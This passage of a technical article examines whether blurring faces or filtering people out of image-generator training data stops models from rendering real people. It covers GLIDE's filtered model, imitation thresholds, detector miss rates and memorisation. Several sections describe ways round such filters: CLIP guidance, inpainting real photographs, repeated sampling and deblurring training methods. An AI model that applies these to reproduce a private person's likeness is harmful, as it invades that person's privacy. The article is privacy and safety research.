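Their first version used a CLIP model that divides a picture into patches 32 pixels wide, and it missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden. Switching to patches 16 pixels wide fixed all the failures they had noticed.

They then ran the classifier on another 1,024 pictures, looked through those it had marked as free of people, and found nobody. This is a good result, but the sample is small for a dataset of this size. People could still remain in up to 0.29% of pictures, or about 290,000 in every 100 million. How well the result reflects the classifier's accuracy also depends on how many of the 1,024 pictures showed people. If 200 did, the classifier could miss up to 1.5% of such pictures and still have a reasonable chance of missing none in this sample.

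OpenAI trained a generator with 300 million parameters on the filtered pictures, compared with 3.5 billion for the full GLIDE. When the team tested it with adversarial prompts, it produced no recognisable images of humans. They concluded that the classifier had missed few enough people. A larger model might learn more from the pictures of people that the classifier missed, so this filter might not be strict enough for one.

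### Worse triangles

Filtering seemed to affect more than pictures of people. OpenAI also trained GLIDE (small), which had the same size and training settings as GLIDE (filtered), on the unfiltered dataset. GLIDE (filtered) drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than GLIDE (small) did, although the filtering wasn't meant to remove either. It was also much worse at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

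Pictures of people often show objects in use, so removing them could plausibly make it harder for a model to learn how people use a calculator, but that wouldn't explain the triangle. The GLIDE team suspect that the filtered model did worse on symbols because it was trained on fewer pictures.

The comparison can't settle this, because the filtered pictures came from a smaller and largely different collection. The hate-symbol filter may also have removed some harmless emblems that looked similar. To isolate the effect of removing people, OpenAI would have needed to train another model on the new collection, leaving the people in and removing the same number of pictures at random.

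Removing images of people from the training data didn't remove stereotypes about them. GLIDE (filtered) generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". For "a religious place", it tended to generate buildings that looked like churches.

Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making pictures fit their prompts better, made the churches more common. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

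$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{none}+s(\epsilon_{prompt}-\epsilon_{none})$$

With s = 1, the formula gives the prediction with the prompt. With s = 3, a common setting for GLIDE, the result is three times as far from the prediction without the prompt. Guidance might exaggerate blurred faces in the same way. If portraits in the training data nearly always have blurred faces and most other pictures have no face, the blur is part of what distinguishes a portrait, and guidance would strengthen it.

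### Getting faces from somewhere else

GLIDE (filtered) failed to draw people on its own, but users can combine it with other models. OpenAI tested such a combination by putting it into a public program that uses CLIP to guide a generator. At each step, CLIP scores how well the unfinished picture fits the prompt, and the program adjusts the picture to raise the score. The CLIP model was trained on unfiltered pictures, so it could steer the generator towards faces that were not in the generator's training data.

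When a CLIP model guided GLIDE (filtered) with the prompt "a happy person", it produced face-like objects, and some of the pictures had recognisable expressions. But the same CLIP model often produced more recognisable pictures when it guided a public generator trained on ImageNet. Releasing GLIDE (filtered) therefore seems to have given users little new ability to generate pictures of people, even though CLIP guidance could partly bypass its filter.

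OpenAI also released a CLIP model trained on filtered data. In OpenAI's tests, this model was not significantly better at making pictures of people than existing public CLIP models.

A simpler way around the filter is to edit an existing photograph. GLIDE (filtered) can do inpainting, in which a user erases part of a picture and the model fills the gap to match a prompt. A user could upload a clear photograph of a real person and change the background or the object in their hand. The face would stay sharp because the model wouldn't have to draw it. *GLIDE* acknowledges that inpainting leaves some potential for misuse.

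### When a filter removes only some people

Most developers want a generator that can draw people, so they may filter out only certain kinds of pictures. This can change the appearance of the people the generator draws. Creţu and colleagues found that when they filtered out one age group, the people their models drew looked older.

An overly strict filter for sexual content could also make a generator worse at drawing bodies, because it may remove harmless pictures of swimmers, dancers and athletes. Stable Diffusion 2.x is a good model to examine, since its developers excluded pictures that scored high for sexual content. But distorted bodies in its output wouldn't be enough to show that the filter was the cause, because PixArt-α also has trouble with hands, and its training pictures included plenty of people.

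## Can a generator trained on a blurred set still learn and render a particular person?

A generator trained on a blurred set can probably still render some very famous people, because face detectors miss enough pictures of them. It probably can't render a private person on request, though it might copy a single photograph of one. Both answers are estimates from related studies. A direct test would train the same generator once on clear faces and once on blurred ones, then prompt both versions for named people. No published test of this kind has turned up, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

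Berrada and colleagues came closest to testing this when they retrained OASIS on blurred faces, but OASIS generates images from label maps, so users can't request a particular person by name.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable test. It collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with Wikipedia articles, from the very famous to the obscure, and had four generators draw each of them four times. Face-recognition software then scored how closely the generated faces resembled the real one. In all four generators, the resemblance tended to be closer for people whose articles get more views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

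For the least-viewed tenth, telling the results for real names from those for invented names was about as accurate as guessing. Given an unfamiliar name, a generator draws a plausible stranger. Likeness also varied between generators. Two versions of Stable Diffusion XL drew the actress Casey Wilson fairly faithfully, while two versions of Flux drew somebody else. Some Flux users suspect that its developers rewrote the captions or removed names from them. If so, removing names may protect people even when their faces stay clear.

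### How many pictures make a likeness?

Article views measure fame, which is only a stand-in for how many pictures of someone a generator was trained on. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted the pictures directly to find the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures of a person above which a generator starts to draw them recognisably.

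The ideal method would be to train a generator repeatedly, with a different number of pictures of the same person each time. One study estimated that this would cost $10 million for someone with 100,000 pictures. It instead compared different people within existing versions of Stable Diffusion.

The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and searched the training captions for each name. A name in a caption doesn't guarantee that the person is in the picture, so they used face-recognition software to compare the pictures with up to ten reference photographs of the person and counted only the matches. Each generator then made 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X". A person's imitation score is the average similarity between their generated faces and their faces in the training pictures.

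Finally, they sorted people by their number of training pictures, from fewest to most, and ran a change-detection algorithm to find where the average score jumps. The first jump is the threshold. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, scores start near 0 and reach about 0.5 for the people with the most pictures.

| Generator | Captioned pictures in training set | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
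|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 369 |

To check the result, 15 people rated the likeness of generated pictures of 40 celebrities, 20 below the threshold and 20 above. Their ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.85. Human judgement agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases, which would be 33 of the 40 celebrities.

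That is good agreement, though the software may do worse on some groups. In a similar check, Alper and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.56 between human and software ratings. The correlation was much lower for Asian (0.36) and Black (0.44) faces than for white faces (0.74). The two teams used different generators and procedures, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The threshold is also an average for a group, and some people will be recognisable with fewer pictures. The thresholds for celebrities and politicians differ by more than 50% (234 against 364), which matters a great deal to somebody with 300 pictures, who falls between them. Verma and colleagues call the two results very close because the gap is a tiny fraction of the whole dataset.

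Comparing different people also requires strong assumptions, including that any two celebrities with 300 pictures each would score about the same. In a test of this assumption on pairs of people whose picture counts differed by less than ten, the average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities. However, some of the averages in this test are negative, so the differences evidently kept their signs, and large differences in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

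The study also makes an equal-effect assumption, that every picture of a person teaches the generator the same amount, but its own exceptions suggest otherwise. Cacee Cobb had a low score despite having 706 training pictures, well above the threshold. She was alone in only six of them. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why the threshold for politicians is lower.

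### What the detector leaves behind

Many captions spell the actress Thandiwe Newton's name "Thandie", so the first count found only 172 pictures of her. That made her score of 0.26 look like an exception of the opposite kind, because celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Including the "Thandie" captions added 12,177 pictures, for a total of 12,349.

CommonPool's face detector missed 9.5% of pictures with faces in its builders' test. At that rate, blurring this training set with it would have left about 1,170 clear pictures of Newton, more than three times the celebrity threshold. For a private person with 20 pictures, it would have left about two clear.

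To find how many pictures someone needs for the clear remainder to reach the threshold, divide the threshold by the miss rate:

| Group and generator | Threshold | Pictures needed if 9.5% are missed | Pictures needed if 5% are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, Stable Diffusion 1.x | 364 | 3,800 | 7,300 |
| Politicians, Stable Diffusion 1.x | 234 | 2,500 | 4,700 |
| Celebrities, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 5,500 | 10,500 |
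| Politicians, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 369 | 3,900 | 7,400 |

A better detector would protect more people, but protecting the most photographed people would require a very low miss rate. Newton would still have more than 364 clear pictures unless the miss rate fell below 3%.

Most well-known people have fewer pictures than that. Hong and colleagues searched a 0.1% sample of CommonPool for the names of people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, and found 45,829 of the names in about 113,000 entries. That scales to roughly 2,500 entries per person in the full pool. If 60% of those entries show the person, which is the average Verma and colleagues found across the people and art styles they studied, each person has about 1,500 pictures.

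The typical figure must be lower still, because a few names account for a large share of the total. Donald Trump's name appears more than twice as often as any other. By this estimate, most of these people would fall short of 3,800 pictures, and those at risk would be the leading politicians, actors, athletes and musicians.

### Are the leftover faces good enough?

The calculation treats the faces that the detector misses as a random sample, but they are mostly small and often dark. A generator can't learn much about someone's features from a face 20 pixels wide. Many of these faces wouldn't have counted towards the threshold anyway, since Verma and colleagues counted only pictures that face-recognition software could match to the person.

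If only a tenth of the leftover faces are large and sharp enough, Newton's 1,170 faces drop to 117, well below the threshold, and a celebrity would need about 38,000 pictures to reach it. Nobody has measured the real share. The 9.5% may also be too high for one person, because it includes group photographs in which the clear face is somebody else's.

Duplicate images make it harder to predict whether a generator will learn a particular person's face. Websites reuse the same publicity photographs, and CommonPool's builders kept identical pictures that came from different web addresses. If the detector misses a face in one copy, it will miss that face in every identical copy.

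For a celebrity with 2,000 pictures, an average of 190 stay clear. If the pictures are all different and the misses are independent, the number will nearly always be within 40 of that, safely below 364. If the 2,000 pictures are instead 20 photographs with 100 copies each, the average is still 190, but there is about a 12% chance of missing four or more photographs, which would leave at least 400 pictures clear.

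In practice, copies of a photograph differ in size and cropping, so the detector would catch some and miss others. A generator also probably learns less about a face from a hundred copies of one photograph than from a hundred different photographs. The copies make it more likely to reproduce that photograph, which is a separate risk.

### Does the size of the dataset matter?

CommonPool has 12.8 billion pictures, far more than either version of Stable Diffusion was trained on. The size of the dataset makes no difference if the threshold is a fixed number of pictures, but if it is a fixed share, 364 pictures in 2.3 billion is equivalent to about 2,000 in 12.8 billion. A celebrity would then need about 21,000 pictures for that many to remain clear after blurring.

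The two sets of thresholds fall in between. Stable Diffusion 2.1's training set was about two and a half times as large, and its thresholds are about one and a half times as high. But it also has a different text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, which Verma and colleagues think explains the difference.

A controlled experiment on unsafe content, rather than faces, suggests that it is the share of such images in the training data that matters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on datasets with different amounts of violence, nudity and other unsafe content, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe pictures.

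| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Number of unsafe training pictures | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 unsafe pictures had much more effect in a dataset of 1 million pictures than in one of 8 million. Each training run processed about 26 million pictures, counting repeats, so a generator trained on the smaller dataset processed each picture about eight times as often. If a developer enlarged a dataset without training for longer, the generator would likewise process a particular person's pictures less often, and they would have less effect.

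The experiment also suggests that a small remainder of unsafe pictures can have a large effect. With 1.2% unsafe pictures, an eighth of the share that produced the worst result, the output was already about 40% of the way from the cleanest result to the worst. A filter that removed most of the unsafe pictures would have removed a much smaller share of the effect than of the pictures.

The study is only an analogy, because it concerns unsafe content and not identities. A generator can put together a violent scene from harmless parts, which probably explains why 16.6% of the output was unsafe even with no unsafe training pictures. It can't put together a particular person's face that way, except by luck. The shares are also very different. Newton's 1,170 clear pictures would be about one in 11 million of CommonPool, although they would still be 9.5% of the pictures with her name.

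### Blurred and clear faces under one name

The thresholds come from generators trained on clear faces. But in a blurred set, a celebrity's 364 clear pictures would be mixed with about 3,500 blurred ones under the same name.

Because a diffusion model's penalty is a squared error, its best prediction when several originals could have produced the same noisy copy is their average, weighted by how likely each one is:

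$$\hat{x}=w\,\bar{x}_{clear}+(1-w)\,\bar{x}_{blurred}$$

The two barred terms are the averages of the clear and the blurred pictures that fit the noisy copy, and w is the probability that the original was clear. At the start there is only noise, so w is 9.5%. If a pixel at the edge of the eye has brightness 60 in the clear pictures and 95 in the blurred ones, the model predicts about 92, close to the blurred value.

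As the noise is gradually removed, chance makes the unfinished face look slightly sharper or slightly more smeared. That shifts w towards 1 or 0, and the next prediction pushes the face further in the same direction. The finished face therefore tends to be either sharp or blurred, with few in between.

A generator that imitated this mixture perfectly would draw a sharp face about 9.5% of the time. Someone who wants a sharp face can generate more images, and the chance of getting at least one is 86% with 20 attempts and over 99% with 50. Blurring would therefore make it less convenient to produce a likeness of a very famous person, but wouldn't prevent it.

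Close-ups would probably be sharp less often than this, because the detector misses few large faces. The prompt may also affect how often faces are sharp, if the captions of clear pictures differ from those of blurred ones.

The generator could also combine what it learned from different people. Blurred photographs of a celebrity still show the hair, colouring and rough shape of the face, and photographs of other people that the blurring missed show sharp eyes and mouths. From these, the generator might produce a sharp face that resembles the celebrity without having the right features. For a politician with a famous haircut, that resemblance could be enough to fool people.

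Image classifiers offer a little support for this. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* found face-selective neurons in networks trained on the blurred ImageNet, and some of them seem to respond more strongly to faces from particular demographic groups. But such neurons in a classifier don't show that a generator could render a particular person.

### Training a generator to undo the blur

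A generator trained in the ordinary way on blurred faces learns to reproduce the blur. A developer who knows how the pictures were altered can instead use methods such as AmbientGAN and Ambient Diffusion, which are designed to learn what clean pictures look like from corrupted ones.

AmbientGAN corrupts the generator's output in the same way as the training pictures before comparing the two. Suppose each face is a single number, either 2 or 8, and blurring moves it halfway towards 5. The blurred dataset then contains only 3.5 and 6.5. The generator produces clear faces, the training program blurs them, and training continues until the blurred outputs match the dataset. They can match only if the generator produces 2 and 8 in the right proportions, so the generator learns the clear faces without receiving any.

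This works only if different collections of clear faces always look different after the corruption. Gaussian blur meets that condition except for the fine detail lost to rounding, and even the rounding errors may partly average out over thousands of photographs of one person. A flat colour doesn't meet it, because every number in the example would become 5 and any set of proposed faces would match.

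Ambient Diffusion trains a model on pictures that have missing pixels. The training program hides more pixels, and the model fills them in. The program has the original values of the pixels it hid, so it can score the result. If a rectangle always covers the face, the program never has a face pixel to score, so the model can't learn faces. If the face detector misses some faces, the model can learn from those.

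A developer would have to choose these methods deliberately, so they don't make an ordinary generator more likely to reveal a face by accident.

### Copying a single photograph

Two clear pictures of a private person are far below any imitation threshold, but a generator might still memorise one of them. Memorisation depends mainly on how often the same photograph appears in the training data, not on how many different pictures of the person there are.

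Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each. Different random starting noise should normally give different pictures. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a possible copy and compared it with the training set, using the distance

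$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where a and b are the two pictures, with values from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values in each. Two pictures counted as the same if the distance was at most 0.15.

They found 94 copies by this rule and 109 by eye. A model can also render a recognisable person without copying a training picture. One generated picture was clearly of Barack Obama, but its distance from each of the nearest training pictures was above 0.3, so it wasn't a copy of any of them.

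About 55 to 63 of the extracted pictures (58%) had a recognisable person as the main subject. If a detector that misses 9.5% of faces had blurred the training set first, five or six of those pictures would have kept a clear face. The real number would probably be lower, because the main subject's face is usually large and easy to detect. But the search covered only the most duplicated pictures, so it may have missed others that could be extracted.

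Most of the copied photographs appeared at least 100 times in the training set. Few private people have a photograph that widespread, but someone in a stock picture or a popular meme might. Removing duplicates would reduce the risk of copying whether or not the detector finds the face.

A generator can sometimes reproduce a picture that appears only once in its training set. Carlini and colleagues also tested the 500 most unusual pictures in the training set of Google's Imagen, and the generator reproduced three, none of which had duplicates. When they tried the same method on Stable Diffusion with 10,000 pictures, it reproduced none. They think Imagen memorised more because it was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset. A developer therefore can't assume that a clear photograph is harmless just because the dataset contains only one copy.

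An attacker usually needs help to find memorised pictures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training data. CommonPool's public table provides both.

Newer generators may memorise less, but the evidence is thin. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 on 500 prompts collected because they produced copies in older versions, and only 39 led to pictures similar enough to a training picture to pass the paper's cut-off. That doesn't show that the newer model memorises little, because it may have memorised different pictures. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) says that newer models still need systematic studies, with prompts matched to their own training pictures.

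Even if a generator learns nothing about someone during its original training, later fine-tuning or a few reference photographs can supply the face.
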